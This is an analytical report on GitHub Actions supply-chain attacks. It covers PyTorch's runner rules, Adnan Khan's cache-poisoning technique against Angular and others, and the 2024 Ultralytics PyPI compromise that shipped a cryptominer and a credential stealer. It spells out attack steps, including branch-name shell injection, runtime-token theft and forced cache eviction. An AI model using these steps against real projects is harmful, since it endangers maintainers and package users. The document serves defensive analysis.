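The credentials for publishing to PyPI, conda and the stable section of PyTorch's download site are not stored on GitHub, so someone has to complete each release by hand. In 2023 the workflow files referred to a stored conda token, which an intruder could have tried to steal in the same way as the others. The manual step protects the credentials, but the person doing the upload still publishes whatever the build produced, so the package's safety depends on the rules about clean machines and builds from scratch.

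PyTorch also says it generally does not rely on GitHub's stored secrets, because an intruder on a persistent runner could easily compromise them. If the project follows this consistently, the weekly workflow no longer has two bot tokens for an altered script to print, a change that would have prevented the most damaging theft of 2023.

Another rule keeps PyTorch's packages off its GitHub release pages, because anyone with write access can overwrite files there. The rule would not have stopped the researchers from retitling a release or attaching a fake file, but users who know where PyTorch publishes its packages have no reason to download one from those pages.

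The merge bot is the most important protection for the main branch. Only the bot and the repository's administrators can merge changes into the main and release branches. Before merging, the bot checks the reviews against a file that lists who may approve changes to which parts of the code. Merge jobs run on ephemeral runners in their own deployment environment, which keeps the bot's credentials away from anyone with access to a test machine.

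The researchers' plan for the main branch did not require those credentials, because one other bot would have proposed the change and a second would have approved it. Isolating the merge bot would not stop this, but the list of approvers could if it excludes the second bot for the files in question.

### What a hostile test can still reach

PyTorch keeps some persistent test machines to use its hardware efficiently and make runners available sooner. It warns that an intruder could stay connected to these machines between jobs, so the central step of the 2023 attack is still possible for someone with write access or an outsider whose run a maintainer approves.

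Even with no stored secrets on these machines, every job still has a GITHUB_TOKEN. PyTorch's published rules do not require this token to be read-only on persistent runners, whereas TensorFlow's repair did. If even one test workflow on such a machine has broad write access, an intruder could again delete logs, create a branch and edit a release page. The other rules should keep that intruder away from the packages that people install, so the likely damage is much smaller than in 2023. Read-only tokens would still be easy to add for tests that do not need write access.

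### New operators and new machines

Responsibility for the runners has changed since the attack. According to PyTorch Foundation's *Working Groups*, the CI pipeline moved to the Linux Foundation, the PyTorch Foundation's parent organisation, in September 2024. PyTorch says its self-hosted runners now operate from the PyTorch Foundation's cloud accounts. Companies still do much of the work. In February 2026, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) credited Meta, AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA with current or planned contributions of hardware, engineering effort and operational expertise to its CI.

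The PyTorch Foundation wants still more organisations to supply runners. Its *PyTorch Multi-Cloud CI Working Group* is designing a system that spans several cloud providers and has drafted guidelines for securing the machines. In *Monitoring and metrics for Runners*, afrittoli describes one of the group's requirements, monitoring for non-ephemeral runners, so the planners evidently expect some of these to remain. The monitoring is meant to catch unstable machines and outages, and it might not reveal an intruder who keeps the machine working.

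PyTorch also accepts test results from machines not connected to its repository. According to PyTorch, outside projects can run its tests in their own workflows and send the results through a relay. Each result comes with an OIDC token, a short-lived signed statement identifying the repository that sent it, and the relay checks that repository against an approved list. The outside machine therefore doesn't need to store a PyTorch password to report a result.

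After the attack, PyTorch's engineers worked on replacing the project's own machines by moving to Actions Runner Controller (ARC), which starts runners as containers on a shared cluster. In August 2024, a PyTorch developer commented on *Use ARC Kubernetes mode to run benchmark*, an issue opened by xuzhao9 (2024), that the project had decided to stop the migration.

By 2026 a migration to ARC was under way again. PyTorch's *Migrating a workflow from EC2 to OSDC* describes how developers can move jobs from Amazon virtual machines to containers, usually by gradually increasing the share moved while keeping the old route available. The new system was already handling a heavy load by June. That month, huydhn (2026), an engineer who signed the work with a Meta address, reported in *BuildKit autoscaling (staging + prod)* a peak of 105 simultaneous container-image builds for one processor type over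 14 days.

The move changes some of the details that the published rules depend on. PyTorch had configured Amazon's image store so that nobody could replace a published container image under its existing label. The new runners fetch their images from GitHub's store, so that protection does not automatically carry over. PyTorch adds a hash to each image's label to identify the build files it came from, but this does not by itself stop someone from replacing the image. The new jobs also use an AWS role set up for them, whose permissions determine what a hostile test could reach in the cloud.

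PyTorch's migration guide does not specify whether every new runner disappears after a single job. Even if they all do, their credentials will still need careful limits. Khan reports that during the 2023 campaign he and Stawinski also developed techniques for exploiting ephemeral runners managed by ARC.

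## How a shared build cache carries code into a release

PyTorch bars shared caches from its release builds because altered files in a cache can reach even a clean machine. Khan (2024) showed in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* how an outsider could exploit this on GitHub-hosted runners. The attack could begin in a job with no stored secrets and only a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN. While building a scanner for dangerous workflows, Khan had at first counted such jobs as false alarms.

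### What a cache is for

A release build can run without a cache, because a cache only saves time. GitHub's *Dependency caching* recommends caching files that rarely change between runs, and says a job should always be able to download or rebuild them if the cache is missing.

*How Developers Adopt, Use, and Evolve CI/CD Caching* (Hasan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 repositories that run GitHub Actions and found that 266 had used caching at some point. These tended to be the more active and popular projects. In these projects, 76 of 332 release jobs (about 23%) used a cache.

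Some maintainers may not realise that their release job uses a cache. Hasan and colleagues counted 100 caching steps in release jobs, and 59 of them were built into a standard step that installs a programming language's tools. Version 4 of the step for Go turns caching on by default.

### Saving, finding and restoring an entry

Three features of GitHub's cache together made it dangerous in 2024. Every job received a credential that could write to its branch's cache, whoever saved an entry could choose its name, and restoring an entry unpacked it without checking which files it held.

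Suppose a workflow caches a folder of downloaded Python packages. The workflow specifies the folder and a formula for the cache entry's name, which GitHub calls the key. A typical key combines the runner's operating system with a hash of the file that lists the project's dependencies. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so when the dependencies change, the key changes and the next job creates a new entry.

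If a job finds no entry under its key and finishes successfully, it packs the folder into a compressed archive and uploads it. It labels the archive with the key and a version, which is a hash of the folder paths and a few other predictable details. Nobody can change the entry after that, though someone with the right permission can delete it.

The runner itself calculates both labels, the key and the version. Khan recorded the traffic between a self-hosted runner and GitHub, imitated it with a script, and found that the cache service accepted any text as a key or version. The service did not check that a key matched the project's dependency file, or that the archive's contents matched its labels.

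A later job calculates its own key and version and requests a matching entry. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*, the search starts in the job's own branch with an exact match, then tries keys that start with the same text, and then any shorter fallback keys the workflow's author has listed. If these all fail, the search repeats in the default branch. It does not check which workflow saved the entry, so a release job will restore files saved by a formatting check if the key and version match.

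Finally, the job downloads the archive and unpacks it. The code that does this receives the list of folders to cache, but in 2024 it did not check the files in the archive against that list. The unpacking program overwrites existing files and, as Khan explains in *Cacheract*, keeps the full paths of the archived files. An archive that should contain only downloaded packages can therefore replace any file that the job's user account is allowed to change, including the source code that the runner has just fetched.

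Khan thought GitHub should have unpacked only the files that belonged in the listed folders. This would have stopped a cache entry from overwriting the rest of the project, but Khan conceded that it might break workflows that depended on the looser behaviour. It also would not have blocked altered files inside the listed folders.

### A credential that nobody asked for

The risk was greater because untrusted jobs could save cache entries too. A job needs a runtime token to use the cache. This token is separate from the GITHUB_TOKEN, and the runner uses it to reach GitHub's internal storage services. GitHub sent it to every job, including jobs in workflows that never used a cache.

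When GitHub introduced the read-only rule in June 2026, it confirmed that every type of event had until then produced a token that could both read and write. The workflow author never handles the runtime token, but a job on a GitHub-hosted Linux runner can get administrator rights without a password, so hostile code can read the token from the runner program's memory.

Maintainers can restrict what the GITHUB_TOKEN may do, but in 2024 those restrictions did not affect the runtime token. The documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, now includes an example of a workflow that is vulnerable to cache poisoning even though the job's GITHUB_TOKEN has no permissions. However, zizmor's *Audit Rules*, the manual for another tool that checks workflow security, describes the attacker as someone with a valid GITHUB_TOKEN. A GITHUB_TOKEN with permission to manage workflow runs helps an attacker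 because it can delete existing cache entries, but Khan's attack works without one.

### Following one altered file

In this example, the image library Ana contributed to has two workflows. One checks whether a proposed change makes the library slower, and the other builds and publishes releases. The check runs the contributor's code in a `pull_request_target` job. The maintainers consider this safe because they have removed the job's access to everything that seems worth stealing.

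| | Speed check | Release build |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone who opens a pull request | A maintainer |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Read-only | Can edit releases |
| Stored secrets | None | PyPI API token |
| Cache key | `linux-deps-4f2a` | `linux-deps-4f2a` |
| Default branch's cache | Can read and write | Can read |

The maintainers have just updated the library's dependencies, so the cache has no entry called `linux-deps-4f2a` yet. An attacker opens a pull request that changes the script the speed check runs. On the runner, the script reads the runtime token and adds a few lines to `options.py`, a file in the tool that builds the library. It then archives the usual packages, including the altered tool, and uploads the archive as `linux-deps-4f2a`. The check finishes, GitHub deletes the machine, and the maintainers close the pull request without merging it.

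Two days later a maintainer starts a release. A new machine fetches the library's code, which is clean, and calculates the key from the dependency file. The key is `linux-deps-4f2a`, so the machine downloads the attacker's archive and unpacks it, which puts the altered `options.py` in the build tool's folder.

When the build starts, the tool loads `options.py` and runs the added lines with the release job's privileges. Those lines can insert malicious code into the package just before the runner uploads it, or send the PyPI token to the attacker for later use.

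As the maintainers intended, the read-only GITHUB_TOKEN prevented the attacker from directly changing the repository's code or releases. But the attack only required the speed check to save a file to the shared cache, which it could do with the runtime token. The release job then ran that file with its more powerful credentials.

A maintainer who inspects the released commit will find nothing wrong with it. By then both machines are gone, and the cache entry may be too. Khan considered this the most worrying feature of the technique, because an investigator could be left with a malicious package and almost no evidence of how it was made.

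### Why the branch matters

If the speed check had used the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, the attack would have failed. The attacker's code would still have received a token that could write to a cache, but GitHub would have stored the entry under that pull request. Only a repeat run of the same pull request could have restored it, so the release job could not have.

GitHub separates caches by branch. A job can restore entries from its own branch and from the default branch, and a job for a pull request can also restore them from the branch the request would change. The default branch cannot restore entries from branches made from it, and those branches cannot restore each other's. The cache service enforced this rule but let the runner choose the cache keys.

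Jobs started by `pull_request_target` or `issue_comment` normally run in the context of the default branch, even when an outsider triggers them. Anything these jobs cached therefore went into the default branch's cache, which jobs on every other branch can read.

Hostile code can get into such a job through a fork's files, template injection, or a malicious update to a package that the job installs. A malicious update does not require an outsider to open a pull request. A nightly test on the default branch could install the package and poison the cache, even if the maintainers had restricted that job's GITHUB_TOKEN. Khan therefore advised never running untrusted code in the default branch's context if any other workflow in the repository uses the cache.

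### Forcing out the old entry

The example assumed that nobody had used the key yet. An attacker can sometimes meet this condition by predicting a future key. Many projects use a bot that opens pull requests to update dependencies, and each pull request shows the new dependency file before anyone merges it. An attacker can calculate the future key from that file and save a poisoned entry under it. GitHub deletes entries that no job has used for seven days, so the maintainers would have to merge the update within a week.

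An entry that stays in use for months is harder to replace, because an attacker cannot delete or overwrite it with the runtime token. Khan got around this by using the cache's size limit. When a repository's cache exceeded 10 GB, GitHub removed the entries that had gone unused the longest. An attacker could upload enough random data to push out the real entries, then save a poisoned one under one of the freed keys.

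In 2024, GitHub ran this clean-up only about once a day, and a normal job might recreate the real entry before the attacker could replace it, so the attacker needed time. Khan found that the runtime token stayed valid for six hours, even if the job ended sooner. An attacker could therefore steal the token during one short job, then fill the cache from another computer while the repository looked inactive.

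### Breaking Angular's builds

Khan tested the method in March 2024 on the repository of Angular, Google's framework for building web applications. One of the repository's workflows used `pull_request_target` to run browser tests on outside contributions without anyone's approval. Its GITHUB_TOKEN was read-only, and the only secret the workflow could access was a token for the browser-testing service. Khan supposed that Google had knowingly accepted this small risk.

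Google could not reproduce the attack on a copy of the repository, so it allowed Khan to try it on the real one. On 9 March Khan used a pull request to get the runtime token, then had jobs in a private repository upload random 300 MB files until Angular's cache was far over its limit. Angular's own jobs used the cache so often that a freed key would probably be taken again within a few minutes. Khan therefore wrote a script that tried to claim the chosen keys once a minute for up to four hours.

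The attempt succeeded. The poisoned cache entry was tiny and contained altered copies of `package.json`, a file that lists a JavaScript project's dependencies and can specify commands to run during installation. Khan had added such a command, and a scheduled Angular workflow ran it.

But Khan had prepared the file a few days earlier, and Angular had since changed the original. The old copy no longer matched the project's record of exact dependency versions, and Angular's CI workflows began to fail. Khan told Google what had happened and which entries to delete.

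The failure made the attack easy to notice, and a more careful attacker would have avoided it. It also confirmed that many of Angular's workflows were restoring a file that an outsider had planted. Khan concluded that the credentials for publishing the documentation sites angular.dev and angular.io were exposed, but does not describe taking them. Google accepted the report on 11 March and paid $1,000. It did not class the problem as a supply-chain compromise, because only the documentation sites were at risk, not the Angular packages that developers install.

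In other projects, an attacker's gains depended on which other workflows shared the cache. At Temporian, a Google library for preparing time-based data, a poisoned entry could reach a job whose GITHUB_TOKEN had write access. At Besu, a program for running part of the Ethereum network, it could expose the credentials for publishing its ready-to-run images. Khan earned $2,000 for the Besu report.

### GitHub's answer and a partial repair

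Khan had also reported the six-hour token to GitHub, expecting a refusal. The report concentrated on how long the token lasted because GitHub already regarded the unchecked unpacking as outside its security responsibilities. GitHub reproduced the findings but replied that they "do not present a significant security risk" and did not qualify for a bounty. It argued that an attacker who had stolen the token could misuse it anyway, and that the six hours only gave them more time. GitHub said it might change the token's lifetime in future.

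Khan agreed that the attack did not technically cross one of GitHub's security boundaries, but argued that extra time improves an attacker's chances. Without it, an attacker would have to keep a job running for hours or break in repeatedly, and a maintainer would be more likely to notice.

GitHub is right that the token theft came first, but the attacker might have stolen the token from a job that the maintainers had deliberately made harmless. The cache then gave the attacker a way into jobs that could do real damage. GitHub kept the caches of different branches separate but let workflows on the same branch share them, which few maintainers would have guessed from the permissions they were setting. Khan recalls in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* that most developers had thought a read-only token and no secrets made such jobs safe.

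In late 2024, around November by Khan's account, GitHub stopped the token from writing to the cache once its job had ended, though the token remained valid for six hours. An attacker then had to do everything while the job was running, which made it much harder to wait for the daily clean-up. The basic technique still worked, because an attacker who could predict an unused key did not have to wait. Someone used a poisoned cache against Ultralytics that December.

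A later change made forced removal easier again. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced that from November 2025 the clean-up would run every hour instead of every 24 hours. Khan describes removal under the new policy as immediate. Either way, an attacker could fill the cache, wait for GitHub to remove the old entries and replace them within the six hours allowed for one hosted job. GitHub (2025) also announced that month that projects can pay for more than 10 GB, but an attacker then only has to upload more data.

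Khan returned to Angular in December 2025 and showed that the attack was still practical. A new test workflow in one of the project's supporting repositories printed each pull request's branch name, which allowed template injection. The workflow again had a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and used no secrets. Khan filled the cache and planted poisoned entries during the job. The next day, a scheduled dependency-update workflow restored one of those entries and sent Khan the Angular bot's personal access token.

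The bot could not write to the main Angular repository, but it could change its own pull requests after a maintainer had approved them, and Angular's automation would leave the approval in place. Khan described how an attacker could use this to get malicious code into Angular's main branch, but did not carry out those steps. Google found the argument convincing enough to classify the report as a supply-chain compromise, and paid Khan $31,337.

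## How four malicious Ultralytics releases reached PyPI

In December 2024 an attacker used the cache technique that Khan had published that spring to compromise Ultralytics and put malicious software on its users' computers. Ultralytics makes a family of computer-vision models called YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once". It distributes them through a single Python package, `ultralytics`, which can find objects in an image, trace their outlines and track them as they move.

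Published download figures for the package differ. Shortly after 20 November 2026, pepy.tech's *ultralytics* page, which counts downloads from PyPI, showed 230,367,055 in total, including 5,148,511 in the previous 30 days. Ultralytics advertises 300 million and had already claimed 225 million in a March 2026 press release. At five million downloads a month, pepy.tech's total that March would have been nearer 190 million, so the company seems to count differently. ReversingLabs, a security company, put the total at almost 60 million at the time of the attack. Such totals include automated builds, which may download the package again on every run, so the number of users is much lower.

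Some people have the Ultralytics package only because other software they use depends on it. One example is the Impact Pack, a popular add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI. According to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*, the Ultralytics package is present in 10% of cloud environments.

### How a branch name becomes a command

The attack began with template injection, which exploits a placeholder in a workflow's command. When the job runs, GitHub replaces the placeholder with real text, such as the name of a pull request's branch. *How to fix the whole catagory of shell injection* (excors, 2024), written for readers of the Linux news site LWN, explains that this happens before the shell, the program that interprets commands, reads the line. The shell therefore receives one finished line, with nothing to mark which words came from the workflow's author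 and which from a stranger.

Suppose the image library has a workflow with the following command, in which BRANCH is the placeholder:

`echo "Checking branch BRANCH"`

`echo` tells the shell to print the text that follows. Ana called her branch `fix-rotation`, so the job's log reads "Checking branch fix-rotation". But shells also run any command written inside `$(...)` and insert its output into the line. If Ana names her branch `$(date)`, the shell runs `date`, and the log reads "Checking branch" followed by today's date. Printing the date is harmless, but Ana could use a branch name to make the library's runner execute a harmful program in the same way.

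The quotation marks in the command do not prevent the injection. GitHub inserts the text before the shell interprets them, so an attacker can supply a closing mark (Woodruff, 2025, *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*). Git does not allow spaces in branch names, which makes longer commands awkward to write, but shells offer other ways to separate words.

The usual fix is to put the branch name in an environment variable, a named value that the shell looks up while it runs the command. The shell then prints `$(date)` as plain text, because it does not search the value for commands.

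### The flaw that came back after ten days

Ultralytics had automated much of its development work. Wiz counted 11 workflows that started tens of jobs an hour. The project also had a bot account, UltralyticsAssistant, and its own reusable workflow step, kept in a separate repository called `ultralytics/actions`. Among other things, this step formatted proposed code and saved the result.

Khan found that an outsider could take over the step through a branch name. GitHub Advisory Database's *GitHub Actions Script Injection in `ultralytics/actions`* (2024), published on 14 August, describes the problem. Much like the command in the example, the step printed details of each pull request in the log, including the branch name. Any workflow that used the step with `pull_request_target` would run the outsider's commands with the main repository's privileges. Khan demonstrated this on a test repository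 with a draft pull request from a second account, and recommended using environment variables to fix the flaw. Ultralytics fixed the step in version 0.0.3.

The flaw returned on 24 August in version 0.0.24, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). This time the step inserted the branch name into a command that fetched the branch's latest changes. StepSecurity describes the change as an accident, which is plausible because the project had gone through about twenty version numbers in ten days.

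After the attack, Woodruff criticized Ultralytics for repairing the lines Khan reported without making sure that nobody could write similar ones (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). The second flaw stayed in place for more than three months. It was exactly the same type as the first, which suggested to Woodruff that the project had added no checks in between.

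### From a draft pull request to the build cache

In the main Ultralytics repository, the `format.yml` workflow ran the vulnerable step whenever someone opened a pull request. It used the `pull_request_target` trigger, so the job could write to the default branch's cache.

On the evening of 3 December, an account called jiwuwgknvm began experimenting. Within five minutes it had opened a pull request containing a script for stealing tokens, according to Snyk. That pull request no longer exists. The next evening, an account called openimbot opened two draft pull requests, numbers 18018 and 18020, from branches whose names contained commands. When `format.yml` processed such a name, the shell downloaded a script and ran it.

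Snyk reports that the two pull requests opened at 19:33 and 19:57 UTC, but GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* places the activity on the first one between 19:57 and 20:32. Either way, the attacker had finished before the first malicious release appeared at 20:51.

The attacker deleted the script, but GitGuardian, which scans public GitHub activity for leaked passwords, had kept a copy. The script searched the runner's memory for the runtime token and the cache server's address, and sent both to the attacker. It was a copy of the demonstration in Khan's article on cache poisoning. GitGuardian found no sign that the script for the second pull request had reached GitHub, and guesses that the attacker did not use it because the first attempt had worked.

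Glenn Jocher, the founder and chief executive of Ultralytics, called the attack sophisticated. Woodruff disagreed, because the attacker had used a ready-made script against a publicly known weakness, and security researchers had documented this kind of entry point since at least 2021. The individual steps fit Woodruff's view, but the attacker had to combine them correctly, and evidence from the previous night suggests that the attacker practised first.

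*GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) says the attacker used the cache because the pull request could not reach the publishing credentials directly. With the runtime token, the attacker could plant files for a job that had those credentials. Woodruff says the target was the pip cache, where Python's installation tool keeps packages it has already downloaded. The release workflow restored this cache when it set up Python. Code from the cache then ran during the build, and two source files in the finished package differed from those in the repository.

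The evidence for this route is mostly indirect but consistent. The stolen items were the ones needed to write to the cache. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* concludes from signed build records that the first malicious releases came through the project's own workflow. The repository did not contain the added code, so it must have entered during the build.

Wiz probably misidentified the entry point as a workflow called "Publish Docs". By Wiz's own description, that workflow used the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, so the release workflow could not have restored anything that an outsider's job cached. Wiz inferred the entry point from a later fix, and the maintainers may well have fixed the same mistake in several workflows.

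The evidence for `format.yml` is stronger. StepSecurity copied the Ultralytics repository, opened a pull request from a branch with a similar name, and saw the workflow send out both its GitHub token and its cache credentials.

### The bot that started the release

The attacker could have waited for the next release to restore the poisoned cache but seems to have started one instead.

The release workflow ran after pushes to the repository, but a condition limited publishing to pushes by Jocher. Woodruff shows that somebody removed this condition and that a push from the UltralyticsAssistant bot then started the release of 8.3.41. Khan inferred that the attacker had one of the bot's credentials, because the workflow changes came from the bot's account.

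GitHub's rules strengthen this inference. An attacker with only the job's GITHUB_TOKEN could not have changed the workflow file, and normally could not have started the release with a push. The bot's personal access token would have allowed both, and Woodruff lists it among the secrets that `format.yml` used.

It is less clear when the attacker took it. The script GitGuardian recovered looked only for the cache credentials, but StepSecurity describes a related script that also collected every stored secret in the job's memory. The related script's author had used an email address at the same domain as the cryptocurrency miner, so it probably came from the same person or group. They may have run it in a separate attempt, perhaps during the test on 3 December.

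If the attacker did control the bot, they could perhaps have used its write access to commit the miner directly to the repository, and GitGuardian finds it interesting that they did not. Altering the package during the build kept the miner out of the code that maintainers and users could read on GitHub, although anyone could see there that the condition was missing from the release workflow.

Little is known about the person behind openimbot. Ultralytics traced the connection to Hong Kong. The account had made ordinary contributions for a long time, then was inactive for about three months before the attack, so its owner may have lost control of it. ReversingLabs considered that explanation but warned that it might be wrong.

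### Why the replacement contained the same miner

Users complained overnight, and 8.3.41 came off PyPI at 09:15 UTC on 5 December. Three and a half hours later, Jocher started the release of 8.3.42, which was meant to be a safe replacement but contained the same malicious code.

The maintainers had not yet found where the malicious code was coming from, as ReversingLabs notes. The release workflow evidently restored the poisoned cache again, so the new package was also infected, although the maintainers could see that the repository was clean and had reason to expect a clean build. Removing the bad release from PyPI had not removed the files that produced it, and people who updated quickly to get rid of the miner could download it a second time.

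Reports about 8.3.42 soon appeared in the same discussion threads, and it was removed from PyPI after an hour. Jocher now wrote that the malicious code seemed to enter through the deployment workflow itself, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. Ultralytics stopped its automatic releases and published a clean version, 8.3.43, later that day. On 6 December, it announced another clean version, 8.3.44, without mentioning the attack.

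Jocher had also announced on Thursday afternoon that Ultralytics had banned openimbot. The ban kept the account out of the project's discussions but did not affect any credentials the attacker had already copied.

### A token left over from an older system

On 7 December, about 36 hours after the removal of 8.3.42, the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. This time they uploaded the files directly to PyPI with an API token, so they did not need a pull request, a cache or the release workflow.

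Ultralytics no longer needed that token, because its workflow already used trusted publishing. But setting up trusted publishing does not cancel existing tokens, and PyPI lets a project use both methods because trusted publishing does not work on every build service. According to PyPI, the token may have been left over from before the change. It was still valid and available to the project's workflow.

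According to PyPI, the first two releases came from the release workflow through trusted publishing and had signed build records. The last two had no such records, and no activity in the repository could explain them. In some retellings, a stored token also published the first two, but PyPI's account is more reliable because PyPI received the uploads and keeps records of how each one arrived.

*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the attacker may instead have taken over Jocher's whole PyPI account. PyPI and Woodruff describe only the use of a token, which was enough to upload both files.

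It is less clear how the attacker stole the token. Woodruff lists it among the secrets taken through `format.yml`. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the pull request could not reach the publishing credentials, and with the script GitGuardian recovered, which did not look for stored secrets. The attacker may have taken the token later, from the release job, where the code from the poisoned cache was already running. A stolen bot credential would have offered another route. Khan pointed out that anyone able to change the workflows could use them to extract their secrets.

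Replacing all the project's credentials on 5 December would have prevented the second pair of releases, whichever route the attacker used. Khan told Ultralytics to assume that the attacker had all the project's secrets, and was "shocked" that it had not done so immediately.

### What each release did

Ee Durbin, a PyPI administrator, published the times for the first two releases from PyPI's internal audit log, and Gooding reproduces them. The times for the other two come from Snyk. All times are in UTC.

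| Version | Available on PyPI | How it got there | What its added code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December 20:51 to 5 December 09:15 | Release workflow, started by the bot account | Ran a miner when a program created a YOLO model |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December 12:47 to 13:47 | Release workflow, started by Jocher | The same |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December 01:41 to 10:08 | Direct upload with an API token | Sent out environment variables when a program imported the package |
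| 8.3.46 | 7 December 02:27 to 10:09 | Direct upload with an API token | Ran a miner on Linux when a program imported the package |

Together, the four were available for a little under 22 hours.

The miner was XMRig, a freely available program that uses a computer's processor to earn the cryptocurrency Monero. In the first two releases, the added code downloaded the matching version of XMRig on Linux machines with Intel or AMD processors and on Macs with Apple chips. A function called `safe_run` then started the miner in the background and deleted the downloaded file. The attacker had placed it next to an existing function called `safe_download` and given it a reassuring description. The code did not install the miner on Windows computers, which led ComfyUI to suspect that the attacker was targeting servers.

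Installing 8.3.41 did not start the miner, and neither did importing it, which loads the package into a Python program. In *Preflight*, Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026) ran the release in a sealed test environment and compared it with 8.3.40. Importing the package alone revealed nothing. When the test program also created a YOLO model, as almost any real user would, the package contacted a new internet address and started a new process. An automated scanner that stopped after the import would have marked the release as clean.

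The attacker dropped this precaution on 7 December and put the code in a file that Python runs on import. The code printed by Schulz and colleagues shows that version 8.3.45 sent the attacker a list of the files in the current folder and the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. This was potentially worse than mining, though several accounts describe both of that day's releases as miners. Schulz and colleagues believe the attacker used it to find out what kinds of machines were installing the package. Version 8.3.46 followed 45 minutes later, with a miner for Linux only.

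The official Python security advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), mentions only mining that begins when a program creates a model, so someone who installed 8.3.45 would not learn from it that their passwords might have leaked. It also wrongly lists the clean versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as malicious, which at worst leads their users to update unnecessarily.

The attacker changed the code that loads and runs Ultralytics models, not the models themselves, although some journalists reported that an AI model had been compromised. Scanners on the model-sharing site Hugging Face flagged several Ultralytics models during the same days, but Schulz and colleagues examined the warnings and concluded that they were false alarms triggered by a legitimate Python function in the model files.

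### How users noticed

The first recorded complaint came at 23:46 UTC on 4 December, less than three hours after the release of 8.3.41. A user of Google Colab, a service for running Python code on Google's computers, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining cryptocurrency. The miner had triggered Colab's automated abuse detection system. Google blocked other Colab users for the same reason.

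The decisive report came at 05:34 the next morning, when a developer called metrizable pointed out that the package on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub. A minute later, someone reported mining to the developers of the ComfyUI Impact Pack, and at 07:50 another Ultralytics user complained that the new version kept their processor at 100%. (Wiz says that the first alert came from the ComfyUI project, but in Snyk's timeline the Colab report and metrizable's both came earlier.) The release stayed on PyPI until 09:15.

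The warning signs on 5 December all came from outside the build system. The tests and the release workflow had finished normally, so the release would have looked routine to a maintainer. Metrizable's comparison was the most useful check because it did not depend on what the added code did. A processor running at full speed and a blocked account are symptoms of mining, and code that quietly copied passwords would have caused neither.

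Woodruff therefore called Ultralytics "very lucky" that the attacker had chosen a miner. That judgement fits the first two releases better than 8.3.45. The response to the second pair was slow even though the attack was already known. Khan announced at about 04:00 on 7 December that 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 were malicious, but both stayed on PyPI for another six hours. It was night in the United States, where Ultralytics is based, which may explain part of the delay.

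### How many computers ran the code

The best direct evidence comes from version 8.3.45, the release that stole data. It sent data from Linux computers to one address at webhook.site, a legitimate service for testing web requests, and data from Macs to another. The attacker used the free version of the service, which stores only the first 100 requests for each address and shows them to anyone who has the address. Both addresses were in the package, so Schulz and colleagues of the security company HiddenLayer could read those requests.

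The first request from a Linux computer arrived 51 seconds after PyPI created the release, and the list was full, at 100 requests, 43 seconds later. Each run of the code sent two requests, one with the environment variables and one with the file names, so the list represents about 50 runs, or one every 0.86 seconds. (Schulz and colleagues give 0.92, but their own figures do not support it.) On Macs the list filled in 70 seconds, or one run every 1.4 seconds. Four of the Mac requests were missing, possibly because the attacker had deleted the traces of their own tests.

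The 50 runs may have involved fewer than 50 victims. The Linux requests came from only 24 internet addresses and the Mac requests from ten, although several computers can share one address. Automated jobs also made up much of the traffic. Of the 196 requests that remained, 94 came from GitHub Actions and 91 from Docker containers, which are packaged environments that developers often use for tests and servers. Some of these were presumably other projects' CI jobs, which installed the newest Ultralytics release for testing. Such jobs may keep access keys in their environment variables, so a stolen release token at one project could expose the credentials of others.

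Version 8.3.45 would have run about 3,200 times on Linux and 1,900 times on Macs if the same rates had continued until 8.3.46 replaced it as the newest version. Schulz and colleagues caution that the numbers would not have kept growing linearly, and about a minute of traffic is a small sample. When Schulz and colleagues sent a test request to the address for Mac data, which was full, the service refused it. Unless the attacker had another way to collect the data, they obtained it from only about 100 runs.

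No similar sample exists for the first two releases, which may have reached more people because 8.3.41 was the newest version for over 12 hours. BeyondMachines' *Ultralytics YOLO11 AI model on PyPI hijacked to inject cryptominer* reports more than 260,000 downloads in 24 hours, but this figure covers every version of the library.

The ComfyUI users most at risk were those who installed an add-on for the first time while a malicious version was available. Updating an add-on usually leaves the packages it depends on unchanged, according to ComfyUI, so most existing users probably kept an older, clean copy of Ultralytics. ComfyUI changed its add-on manager to warn anyone who had one of the first two malicious versions and to keep Ultralytics at version 8.3.40.

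## What signed build records showed and what they missed

Ultralytics used PyPI's trusted publishing, so its release workflow produced signed build records, called attestations. PyPI introduced these on 14 November, 20 days before the first malicious release (PyPI, 2024). The attestations for 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were genuine and identified the right workflow and commit. They helped investigators a great deal but could not have warned users, because the attacker's code got into the package before the workflow signed it.

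### How a workflow proves its identity to PyPI

Suppose the maintainers of the image library switch to trusted publishing. They register their release workflow, `release.yml`, with PyPI and delete the API token they had stored on GitHub. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains what happens at the next release:

1. The release job asks GitHub for an OIDC token, a short-lived signed statement of the workflow's identity. The job needs a permission called `id-token: write` to do this.
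2. GitHub issues a token that lists facts about the job, including its repository and workflow file.
3. The job sends the token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and looks for a project that has registered a matching workflow.
4. If there is one, PyPI sends back an API token that lasts 15 minutes and works only for projects that have registered this workflow.
5. The job uploads the package files with that API token.

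PyPI also checks the permanent ID of the repository's owner. Otherwise, someone could claim a GitHub username the owner had given up, recreate the repository and publish under the library's name.

The main advantage is that the maintainers no longer have a long-lived token that attackers could steal. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes attackers who edited workflows in many repositories to send stored PyPI tokens to outside servers. They obtained some tokens but apparently never used them on PyPI, which cancelled them. If a project had already deleted its stored token, the altered workflow would have had none to send.

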